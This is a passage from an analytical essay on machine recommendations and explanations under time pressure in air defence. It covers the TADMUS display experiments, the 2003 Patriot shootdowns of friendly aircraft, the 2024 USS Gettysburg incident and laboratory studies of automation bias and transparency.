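Eight teams can still provide good evidence about things that happen many times in every run, such as questions about altitude. Each team worked both with and without the prototype, so the results do not depend on one group being more skilled than the other.

The experiment could not separate the effects of the modules either, because the officers received clearer figures, graphs, reminders and reasons all at once. The fall in questions about sensor data suggests that the clearer figures helped. There is no comparable result for the table of evidence, only the opinions of officers who knew the job. They said the table helped substantially when data conflicted and they had time, and they rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft.

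Officers found the mostly textual modules harder to use than the graphical ones. They also disliked the comparison to normal values and did not use it as intended, so the designers dropped it from the second version. The officers' reaction counts slightly against the theory, because the designers had built that module specifically to support feature matching, the strategy officers used most.

### Where the officers looked

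During the experiment, observers noted once a minute whether each officer was attending to the prototype, and officers were doing so in 66 per cent of the samples. They mostly used the upper half of the screen, which showed the figures, the graph and the planned actions. The table of evidence was in the lower half.

Morrison, Marshall and colleagues (1997) later measured this more precisely in *Eye Tracking in Tactical Decision Making Environments*, using head-mounted eye trackers. They got usable recordings from seven officers, each in two scenarios. The officers looked at the prototype about 5.5 times a minute, and the average look lasted no more than about three seconds, which is enough time to read 12 words. An officer could take in an arrow or a short line in one look, but would need more than 20 looks to read the 280-word explanation from 1988. The results were preliminary and varied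 widely between officers, especially in the busier scenario.

The researchers also showed officers still pictures of the screen and asked questions about them, but had analysed only one officer's answers. This officer looked at the table of evidence in one trial out of five when asked what priority a track deserved, and in all five when asked why the officer's own assessment might be wrong. Data from one person cannot establish how officers in general behave, but it seems plausible that people read counter-evidence mainly when someone asks them for it, and a busy captain may need a colleague whose job is to ask.

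To answer that question, the officer also looked across nearly the whole screen. Morrison and colleagues concluded that the design might not support critical thinking as well as it could, and proposed concentrating the relevant information in particular modules that officers could read in quick glances.

### From the laboratory to the fleet

In September 1998 the display was still a prototype, due for its first formal test aboard a ship the following year, according to Schmorrow's *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress* (1998). Schmorrow gave the second version to 12 officers who had served in combat information centres but had no training on the new screens. Only six correctly identified which tracks were potential threats. Most mistook the graph of an aircraft's altitude and distance for a report on their own ship's weapons. Training would presumably have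 prevented many of these mistakes, but they show that people have to learn what a picture means before they can read it quickly. The officers still liked the system. The study did not cover the table of evidence.

The programme's last experiment was meant to combine the display with training. Johnston, Paris and Smith set out the plan in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* in 1999. Eight six-person teams would use the ordinary simulator, and eight others would have the display and about five and a half hours of training in decisions and teamwork. Five more teams had used the display without the training in 1998, to refine the procedure. The researchers planned to compare the teamwork of these five teams with that of the other two groups to see what the display itself contributed.

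The training came closer to everyday use. The Navy refined one part of it, a method for teams to review their own mistakes, to support instructors aboard ships. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe a self-paced computer trainer based on the programme's findings. Instructors could also use the display for training, by replaying a scenario and pausing it when a team had to choose. Officers could then study the evidence without a deadline and plan what to do next time, when they might have only a few seconds.

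### Answering objections in advance

Canadian defence researchers later tried to shorten explanations by predicting what an officer would question. Irandoust and Benaskeur, in *Argumentation-based Decision Support in Naval Command & Control*, propose software that recommends which of several threats a ship should engage first. It gives each threat a score for the options the ship has against it, with zero meaning none. For two threats, A and B, the score for an order of engagement is a product:

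score (A, then B) = score of A now × score of B once the ship has dealt with A

Suppose A is the more dangerous of two threats, A and B. If the ship engages A first, it has three options against A now but none against B afterwards, because B will have entered a blind zone of the radar that guides the missiles. The score for that order is 3 × 0 = 0. If the ship engages B first, it has two options against B now and one against A afterwards, so the score is 2 × 1 = 2. The software therefore recommends engaging B first, although most officers would expect to start with A.

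The software gives the blind zone as its reason and keeps answers ready for likely objections. If the officer wants to wait until B leaves the blind zone, the answer may be that B will be out of range by then. If the officer wants to turn the ship, there may not be enough time. When a fixed rule forbids an option, the software gives that reason alone. Otherwise it starts with a few arguments, two in the published example, and adds others one at a time if the officer keeps objecting.

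This suits quick decisions because officers read only what relates to their own doubts. But Irandoust and Benaskeur wanted the software to convince officers who might otherwise reject its advice, and they report no test of whether officers could still tell when the advice was wrong. Their example starts with both objects already classified as hostile. On the Vincennes, software of this kind could have explained which target to engage first without checking whether the aircraft was a fighter. The researchers planned to extend the method to judging threats and were designing the whole system for the Canadian Navy.

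## 2003 to 2024: shootdowns of friendly aircraft by Patriot and the USS Gettysburg

The US Army's Patriot missile system classifies the objects it tracks, whereas the Aegis system on the Vincennes left that to the crew. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot classified two allied aircraft as enemy missiles, and Patriot batteries shot both down, killing three airmen. In December 2024 the crew of the Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser like the Vincennes, mistook a US Navy fighter for a cruise missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived.

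### How Patriot classifies a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a van from which two people control engagements. The system identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answer an IFF query, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises a British inquiry. When a track meets the stored criteria for a type of missile, the matching symbol appears on the operators' screen.

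Two types of missile mattered in 2003, ballistic and anti-radiation. Ballistic missiles climb and then fall on an arc towards a target on the ground. Anti-radiation missiles home in on a radar's emissions, so radar operators who see the symbol for one approaching have reason to think they are the target.

Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each launch, and in automatic mode the operator can only veto it. The software classifies the track in both modes, so even an operator who must approve the launch starts from the software's label.

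The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq and described its operating protocol there as largely automatic. Heavy missile attacks would require automatic operation, because two people cannot individually examine 20 missiles that arrive within a minute.

### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The leading aircraft landed safely, according to Shukla's *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026). The other had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator.

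The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track by IFF and got no answer. The track met all the criteria, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. The RAF board of inquiry found that they had complied with those rules.

The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide, long enough to read 240 words at the average rate. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied the Patriot incidents for the Army, gives less than ten seconds for the same engagement, or about 40 words, in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The figures may measure different things, such as the time the crew had and the time they took.

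The crew believed they had to fire before an incoming missile hit them, but the speed of their decision was partly a choice. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, but Shukla points out that nobody expected anti-radiation missiles in that area.

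An IFF reply would have prevented the engagement. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the Tornado did not reply. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The aircrew had procedures for flying without IFF but no reason to use them.

Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The same power failure might have disabled Mode 1 too, though the board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely.

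The battery had little other information. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board believed that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt, according to Ding's *Machine Failing*, a study of software's role in military accidents. The pilot was right that a radar had locked on but mistook a friendly battery for an enemy one. A Kuwaiti pilot reportedly also mistook friend for enemy in March 2026, shooting down three US F-15Es. Neither Ding nor the Defense Science Board says how long the F-16 pilot had to decide. More detail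 about the radar signal would have helped only if it distinguished a Patriot from an Iraqi system.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq as it returned to its carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White had named avoiding Patriots as one of his main concerns in his last e-mail home. Other pilots shared this concern because Patriot radars often locked on to their aircraft.

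This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Operators at two batteries and a command centre took it for one too, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of accidents. The military's summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, says the command centre's staff had to launch quickly. They ordered the battery that seemed to be under attack to launch status, and two interceptors launched. If that battery was in automatic mode, that order may have been the last decision a person made before the launch.

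The military's summary did not explain the misidentification. In 2004, Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offered what he called an informed guess that the missile existed only in the radar data. According to Ding, when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic trajectory, or "ghost track".

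If this explanation is right, the agreement between the two batteries was weak evidence, because the same interference could mislead both. Some of the Vincennes's officers may likewise have counted one stray IFF reply as two reports. A rationale that cited the neighbouring battery as confirmation would have made the command centre more confident without giving it any new evidence. The explanation remains unproven, and the Defense Science Board warned that the data were often too limited to establish exactly what had gone wrong in these incidents.

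### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

In the 30 days of fighting that the board studied, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or roughly 4,500 friendly flights for every missile engaged. About 60 batteries were deployed, so together they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a very rare error was likely to happen.

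Suppose, for example, that the software recognises all nine missiles and mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It will then produce about four false missiles in 41,000 flights:

share of missile labels that are wrong = 4.1 ÷ (4.1 + 9) ≈ 31%

This software is right about 99.99 per cent of friendly flights, but when the missile symbol appears, there is almost a one-in-three chance that the object is an aircraft. A rationale that gave the first figure without the second would badly mislead the operator.

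US Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But the batteries carried out only 11 engagements, so the two mistakes make up 18 per cent of them, which is the rate Hawley reports. Ding gets 25 per cent by including the F-16 incident, although in that case the pilot fired and the battery did not. The underlying rate is very uncertain because there were so few engagements. A 95 per cent confidence interval around Hawley's figure runs from about 2 to 52 per cent.

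Patriot worked as intended against missiles. Eight of the nine interceptions clearly succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused coalition casualties. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation of the F/A-18 shootdown, reported that the Army praised the system for this record. If operators had deliberated longer over each missile, they might have intercepted fewer.

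The Defense Science Board accepted that an automatic system made sense against heavy missile attacks, but thought it poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft. It also criticised the IFF equipment. Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

### How crews learned to trust the system

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation" and asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out how the Army had got into this position. In 2004 Hawley and colleagues read documents from the inquiries, interviewed people around the base and watched crews train.

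They traced the problem back many years. As Patriot became more automated, operators went from controlling the system to supervising its software, but designers gave little thought to what that job required or whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct this, and the crews' training and procedures did not include a warning about it.

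Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and its users became still more confident in it. Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. The Army's board of inquiry later judged Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training.

The Patriot crews showed automation bias because the Army had trained them to believe the display. Officers on the Vincennes, by contrast, had believed each other over an accurate display. A crew trained like the Patriot crews might well read a machine's reasons as further grounds for firing. Hawley cautions against blaming the operators too much, since they did what they had learned from their training and the system's culture.

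The specialists in human performance had missed the problem too. Their reviews of Patriot, which began in the 1980s, concentrated on controls, displays and users' opinions. When later tests revealed human mistakes, people often dismissed them as training issues to fix afterwards, and never fixed most of them. None of the reviews mentioned the Vincennes, although Patriot had much in common with the ship's Aegis system and the case was well known in the field.

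Hawley's account is more convincing because he criticises his own profession. But he explains how the Army ended up with such a risk and does not reconstruct each step the operators took, so his account cannot show that a better-trained crew would have held fire.

### Decisions made before the war

Ding looks further back, to how the Pentagon buys software. The Pentagon has usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and soldiers try it near the end, when major changes are expensive. Raytheon developed Patriot's upgrades this way. Ding quotes Hawley's recollection of an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect could change the settings by landing on it. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

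Ding finds the same pattern in Aegis. In the 1970s an engineer at its main contractor argued for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, but the designers left it out, so the Vincennes did not have one.

Hawley and Ding agree on much of this but differ over what better operators could have achieved. Hawley wants operators with enough expertise to question the system. Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because Patriot's IFF problems left them very little time or information to overrule a classification. The Tornado case supports Ding's point about information, since the Patriot crew apparently had nothing that contradicted the symbol. It is less clear that they lacked time, because a minute may be long enough to see whether a track changes.

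Ding proposes involving users from the start and revising software in short cycles. The evidence for this remedy is thinner than for the diagnosis. It comes mainly from the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, when demand overloaded the US Air Force's flight-scheduling software and programmers repaired it within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission and that a mishap there would have had different consequences.

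Earlier contact with users might have led to missile criteria that crews could adjust to the local threat. It would have been less likely to reveal the ghost tracks, because they depended on an unusual arrangement of radars.

### Whether a stated reason would have helped

If the symbol for the Tornado had come with a short rationale, such as "classified as a missile because of its speed and descent", the crew could have read those ten words in under three seconds. The rationale would have been true, but the crew could have checked it only against the same radar, which would have shown the same speed and descent.

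The mistake was in classifying the aircraft as a missile from those figures. The stored criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the RAF board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The sentence would not have told the crew any of this. After training that emphasised trust in the system and early firing, they would probably have found it reassuring.

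An expert might have made better use of it. Aircraft also descend to land, so a descent near an air base is weak evidence of a missile. An expert who thought of this could have spent the rest of the minute watching the track or calling the neighbouring battery, but might have had the same doubt on seeing the symbol alone.

A less experienced crew would have needed a different rationale, such as "fits missile or aircraft landing at Ali Al Salem; no Mode 4 reply; Mode 1 not checked, no codes loaded". It takes about five seconds to read and includes a second possibility and a check that nobody has made. The software could produce it without contacting anyone if someone had already entered the air base's location.

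If the ghost-track explanation is correct, even this would have failed for the F/A-18, because the radar data were false. The crew would have needed data from a separate source, such as a radar aircraft or an Aegis ship. The Defense Science Board found that the communication links between these systems and the ability to match their tracks did not exist.

### What changed after 2003

The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warn the crew of every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence was carrying out the inquiry's recommendations by May 2004. In the United States, the Defense Science Board called for repairs to Mode 4, safe corridors for returning aircraft and more control for Patriot operators.

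The US Army developed new software to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq. It also recognised that two people in a van were no longer enough, so it tried out a larger control centre at battalion level, similar in concept to a warship's combat information centre.

The crews who were to test the new system trained in 2005 and 2006. They completed the planned exercises but did not reach the required performance. Hawley writes that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that produce them, were still far too frequent during the test. Army evaluators concluded that operators needed more training for the new software than the Army's standard provided. The Army then began to revise its training to emphasize drills less and active thinking more.

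### The Gettysburg

The Gettysburg was in charge of air and missile defence for the ships around the US carrier Harry S. Truman. It entered the Red Sea on 18 December 2024, three days before the shootdown. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking ships in the Red Sea with missiles and drones. On the night of 21 December the Truman's aircraft struck Houthi targets, and the Houthis responded sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected.

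The Navy published a redacted report on its investigation in December 2025. The times below come from Shukla and from Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:15 | The Gettysburg reports losing Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share their positions |
| Just after 21:00 | Link 16 comes back |
| 21:51 | The last strike aircraft is back on the carrier, but patrol and refuelling aircraft are still flying |
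| 23:23 | The Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks |
| 23:24 | The ship announces an engagement and fires its first missile |
| About 40 seconds later | It fires a second missile at the other track |
| 23:25 | A military lawyer on the strike group's staff sees that a supposed missile is marked as friendly |
| About 23:30 | The strike group's battle watch captain has still not ordered the ship to hold fire |

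Air Force Times puts both launches about a minute later than Shukla does. The Gettysburg's captain therefore had roughly one to two minutes, perhaps slightly less or more, since the published times are given to the nearest minute. If the tracks had been cruise missiles, the threat would have set that deadline.

Both aircraft were F/A-18s coming in to land. The first was flying at 300 knots, had descended to about 2,000 feet and had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its crew saw the launch and assumed the ship was shooting at a drone, until the missile turned towards them. The second fighter was five miles behind the first. Its pilot accelerated and turned, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the aircraft.

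### Failures that nobody on watch knew about

The Gettysburg should have had several ways to recognise the fighters, but Link 16 had been dropping out for weeks. The IFF was also failing, on average 11 times a day in the week before the shootdown, according to Shukla, and five times in the final five hours. Its crew did not report those five failures to the strike group.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes intermittent faults in which the display showed outdated IFF information or left out encrypted replies. The people on watch during the shootdown did not know that the IFF was not working.

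At about the same time, the ship had reduced its main radar's coverage to let a helicopter land, and the radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead had a fault. The watch was also changing over, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The fighters appeared on their screens as "unknown", and anyone who thought Link 16 and IFF were working would have expected a friendly aircraft to appear as friendly.

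The value of a missing IFF reply as evidence depends on the state of the equipment:

weight of a missing reply = chance that a missile shows no reply ÷ chance that a friendly aircraft shows no reply

A missile never replies to an IFF query. Suppose that 2 per cent of friendly aircraft also show no reply when the IFF equipment is working. A missing reply is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If the equipment is down half the time, about 51 per cent of friendly aircraft show no reply, and the ratio falls to about two. If it is always down, the ratio is one, and a missing reply is no evidence of a missile. The operator's screen would show the same words, "no IFF reply", in all three cases.

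If the ship's software had displayed its reasons that night as "unknown, inbound, no IFF reply, not on Link 16", the crew could have read them in a few seconds, but the decision to fire would have looked better supported than it was. Eight more words, "IFF has failed five times in five hours", would have shown the crew how little the missing reply meant. Similarly, a "no IFF reply" message at the Patriot battery in 2003 would have concealed that nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes.

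The equipment had been unreliable all week, so the crew could have learned about the failures before the last minute. Each watch could have received a notice as it came on duty, when there was time to read it and ask questions.

However, software can report only the faults it detects. If it displays an old IFF reply as a current one, it may also report that the IFF is working properly. A crew can guard against this by querying an aircraft they have already identified. The RAF wanted its pilots to make a similar check with a controller after take-off.

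### The calls to stop

The strike group operated under what the Navy calls command by negation. The Gettysburg could act within the strike group commander's intent unless someone countermanded it, so the commander's staff on the Truman could veto an engagement. But the ship fired within about a minute of announcing the engagement. To stop the first missile, someone on the carrier would have had to hear the announcement, work out which track it referred to, recognise the track as one of their own aircraft and get an order back to the ship within that minute.

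They had 40 seconds longer to stop the second, and by then some people knew something was wrong. The lawyer had seen the friendly marking, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." According to TWZ, calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The Gettysburg also targeted a third fighter but did not fire at it.

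Nobody told the crew of the approaching helicopter about the engagement either. The launch dazzled their night-vision goggles, and the ship fired again while the helicopter was still nearby.

Shukla argues that command by negation suits conditions in which every system works, and that the known faults called for tighter control. Tighter control could mean requiring the carrier's approval for some engagements when IFF or Link 16 is unreliable. A real missile could arrive while the ship was waiting for an answer, so the group would have to decide beforehand which tracks the ship could still fire at without approval.

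### The Navy's finding

The investigators concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given the "totality of information" available to the captain. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, they called it "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that people throughout the chain of command had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. They also acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond the captain's control, had limited his options, and that his team could not help him understand the situation.

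This standard is demanding because a captain with a minute or two to decide cannot review all the information held by the ship's systems and crew. But it is fairer than it appears, since some of the important facts were hours or days old. The crew could already have known that the IFF kept failing and which aircraft had yet to land.

The Gettysburg had joined the operation badly prepared. It had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and a shortage of supply ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. It took no part in planning the strike. Its crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defensive fighters.

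Accounts of the investigation disagree about how much the equipment mattered. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, but also lists the IFF malfunction among the reasons the fighters appeared as unknown. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) does not mention the IFF. It attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, cohesion across the group, and "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning colleagues who speak up when they see a mistake.

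The explanations are compatible. The faults kept the fighters from appearing as friendly, and the crew did not know enough about the faults or the flight plan to doubt what they saw.

The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including an IFF software problem that also affected other types of ship, and has begun 15 training initiatives. It also set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to bring the lessons of accidents into training. The published report leaves out many of the investigators' conclusions, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether a crew would now learn in time that its IFF had stopped working.

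## 2004 to 2026: experiments on explanations under time pressure

Investigators could reconstruct what the Gettysburg's crew saw, but they could not repeat the incident with a different display. In an experiment, researchers can show a machine's reasons to some people and not to others, change the time limit, and count how often each group accepts wrong advice. Few of these experiments have used military crews, and most participants have been students or people paid to do short tasks online.

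In 2004 Mary Cummings, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former US Navy fighter pilot, warned that people might accept a computer's advice too readily when decisions were urgent. One example was the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller can redirect to a new target in flight. The missile uses up fuel while the controller decides, so it can reach fewer and fewer targets. Tests of a simple mock-up showed signs of automation bias, and giving the software more of the work did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance. The tests compared amounts of automation, so they did not show whether controllers would have caught more mistakes if the software had given its reasons.

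### Choosing between uncrewed vehicles

Researchers in Australia have studied that question with a simulated task. In each mission, the participant picks one of two uncrewed vehicles to search an area. The better choice depends on travel time, fuel use and how easily someone could spot the vehicle. It also depends on how much each factor matters for the mission and on conditions along the route, such as rain. A program called the Recommender proposes one vehicle, and the participant either accepts it or picks the other. The researchers vary how much of its reasoning the program displays, which they call its transparency.

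In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students up to 25 seconds for each of 200 missions. The Recommender, an automated aid, was wrong in a quarter of the missions. For half of the missions, it showed only the weight it gave each factor. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle it rated better on each factor, with bar charts of how it had calculated the scores.

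When the Recommender was wrong, it had overlooked a condition or miscalculated its effect, and the charts contained the evidence. If it had overlooked rain, for example, the map had a rain symbol but the chart did not. The table gives the results for the 64 students who saw no confidence score.

| | Less reasoning shown | More reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
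| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

Psychologists often express such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. A value of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Showing more reasoning had a fairly large effect on accepting correct advice (0.70), a smaller one on speed (0.42) and no detectable effect on rejecting wrong advice.

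At these rates, students wrongly rejected about 11 recommendations per 100 missions (75 with correct advice and 25 with wrong advice) when they saw less reasoning, and about seven when they saw more. They wrongly accepted about seven either way. In air defence, a crew that wrongly rejects a warning may let a missile through, and a crew that wrongly accepts one may shoot down an airliner. If the same pattern held there, showing more reasoning would reduce the risk of missing a missile but not the risk of shooting down an airliner.

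The overall gain was modest. The students chose correctly in about 82 per cent of missions with less reasoning and in 86 or 87 per cent with more. They had chosen correctly in 84 per cent of practice missions without the Recommender.

### Confidence scores

The other 67 students in this experiment also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers had told them that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent, and the program was right that often. Operators rarely have such good information about what a confidence score means.

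The students used the labels. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, they took longer and rejected 74 per cent of its wrong advice, compared with 64 per cent when it was highly confident. But they also rejected more of its correct advice, and overall they did no better than the students who saw no labels.

The students checked the high-confidence recommendations and were right about 88 per cent of the time, but they would have been right 90 per cent of the time if they had accepted them all. On the lower-confidence recommendations, they were right about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent if they had accepted them all. This suggests that a reliable confidence score could help a hurried reviewer decide which recommendations to check. Accepting high-confidence recommendations without checking them would be risky for lethal decisions, because one in ten was still wrong.

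### Halving the time

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, used the same kind of task with time limits of 25 and 12 seconds. With the shorter limit, participants used the advice less accurately and felt a heavier workload. Showing more of the machine's reasoning improved their accuracy but did not reduce the harm done by the shorter limit. Tatasciore and Loft concluded that time pressure can affect how people process even highly transparent information.

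Twelve seconds is close to the average time that students in the 2024 experiment took for a correct decision when they had 25 seconds, so it is not an extreme limit for this task. The participants therefore lost accuracy when they had roughly enough time for an average decision but no extra time for a difficult one.

### Reasons on request

A designer might try to save time by showing the full reasoning only to operators who ask for it. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments, one with 73 students who had 24 seconds per decision and another with 88 who had 30 seconds. The Recommender was wrong in a fifth of the missions. The extra reasoning appeared without delay and added little clutter.

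Students asked for it in 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second. In the second, 21 of the 88 never asked and 12 always did. Students in the first experiment asked more often when they had rated a mission as difficult. Higher stakes made no significant difference, although a mistake on a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus. Their decisions were no more accurate when they could choose than when the display was fixed.

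Similarly, most users of the Navy's 1988 expert system never asked to see how its rules had led to a conclusion. People may be right to skip the reasons in an easy case, but they have to recognise which cases are easy. The officers on the Vincennes who believed they were facing an F-14 had little reason to ask for an explanation.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues also pooled six of the group's experiments. On average, when the program displayed more of its reasoning, participants decided faster, had a lighter workload and trusted it more. They accepted more of its correct advice but did not reject more of its wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with it.

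### Other results with operators

Studies of similar tasks do not all agree. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which people managing several uncrewed vehicles decided more accurately, and no more slowly, when they were shown more of the machine's reasoning. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* includes studies in which people became better at accepting correct proposals and rejecting incorrect ones.

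In a review for Australia's defence science organisation, Bhaskara noted that the highest level of transparency did not always produce the best outcome. In a later experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people who saw more of the machine's reasoning rejected less of its wrong advice and became worse at telling good advice from bad.

*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023) suggests a possible reason. Participants could check the program's advice with a calculator, for a small financial penalty. Those who saw more of the program's reasoning used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. They seem to have treated the displayed reasoning as a substitute for checking.

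People may read more critically when they expect mistakes. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, the researchers told participants before each set of missions how reliable the program would be. Seeing more of the program's reasoning helped participants reject wrong advice when they knew the program was unreliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable. This result supports warning each watch about known faults, such as the Gettysburg's failing IFF.

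Another approach is to give people information without a recommendation, so they have to reach their own conclusion. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found signs that participants examined the information more closely when they got no recommendation. But the extra information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. The Navy's designers had preferred displays that show the situation to displays that recommend an action. This result suggests that interpreting a situation display may take more work than some people can do in 30 seconds.

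### Puzzles with a timer

In the vehicle experiments, participants saw the advice and the reasons from the start. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it is better to make people decide by themselves first. Participants played doctors treating aliens, and had to work out which medicine to prescribe from each alien's list of symptoms and its own set of rules. The AI recommended a medicine and explained the choice by naming an intermediate symptom that led to it.

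Some participants saw this advice before they decided. Others made a first choice without help, then saw the advice and could change their minds. Earlier research had found that deciding first reduces overreliance, though it can take longer. To create time pressure, the researchers put two timers on the screen, one for the session and one for each puzzle.

In the main experiment, 316 participants worked for 20 minutes, either with or without time pressure. Under time pressure, those who saw the advice first were faster than the other groups and accepted more wrong advice. This pattern did not appear among participants without time pressure. A display that works well in a test without time pressure may therefore work worse with a deadline.

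In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the timers switched on and off every five minutes. After working under time pressure, people tended to keep working the same way once the timers were gone. If military reviewers behave similarly, they may keep skimming in a quiet hour after a busy one, even though they have time to read.

Some people also relied on the AI much more than others, and their behaviour in the first half of a session predicted their behaviour in the second. Only participants who relied on it less did better with its help than either they or the AI would have done alone. Swaroop and colleagues suggest slowing heavy users down by making them decide first. A military unit could look for such people during training.

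It also matters whether time is short before or after the AI makes its suggestion. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people relied more on an AI's suggestions when they had little time to look at the problem beforehand, and followed them less blindly when they had enough time afterwards. An officer with 60 seconds could spend the first 20 on the raw data and the rest on the machine's reasons, but an officer with ten seconds would have little time for either.

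### Hotel reviews

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 24 reviews, participants first decided alone and then saw the AI's verdict. A third of them saw only the verdict, another third also saw highlights on the words in the review that had influenced it, and the rest also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong half the time.

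Participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer, and on some reviews they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one. In the time-pressure condition, they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the money.

Without added time pressure, the ChatGPT explanations helped people accept good advice and resist bad advice. Time pressure cancelled this benefit. It also made people who were shown highlighted words worse at both, and some participants said they had just gone along with the AI. Overall accuracy fell slightly.

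Participants took about 20 seconds per review under time pressure and 30 seconds without it. Haduong and Smith concluded that participants under time pressure had rushed, since they had time to spare. But the reviews were 45 to 120 words long, so reading one at the average rate takes 11 to 30 seconds, not counting time spent on the advice. The limit was tight for the longest reviews, so some participants may have been short of time as well as anxious about it.

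The ChatGPT explanations also gave people little to check. Haduong and Smith had asked ChatGPT to justify a verdict that another program had already reached, and it could have justified the opposite verdict just as easily. In one explanation, ChatGPT called a review deceptive because it praised the hotel too much and mentioned no drawbacks. A reader can confirm that the praise is there but still not know whether the review is fake. Unaided, people are right only about 55 per cent of the time on this task, so more careful reading might not have helped much.

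### How much people read

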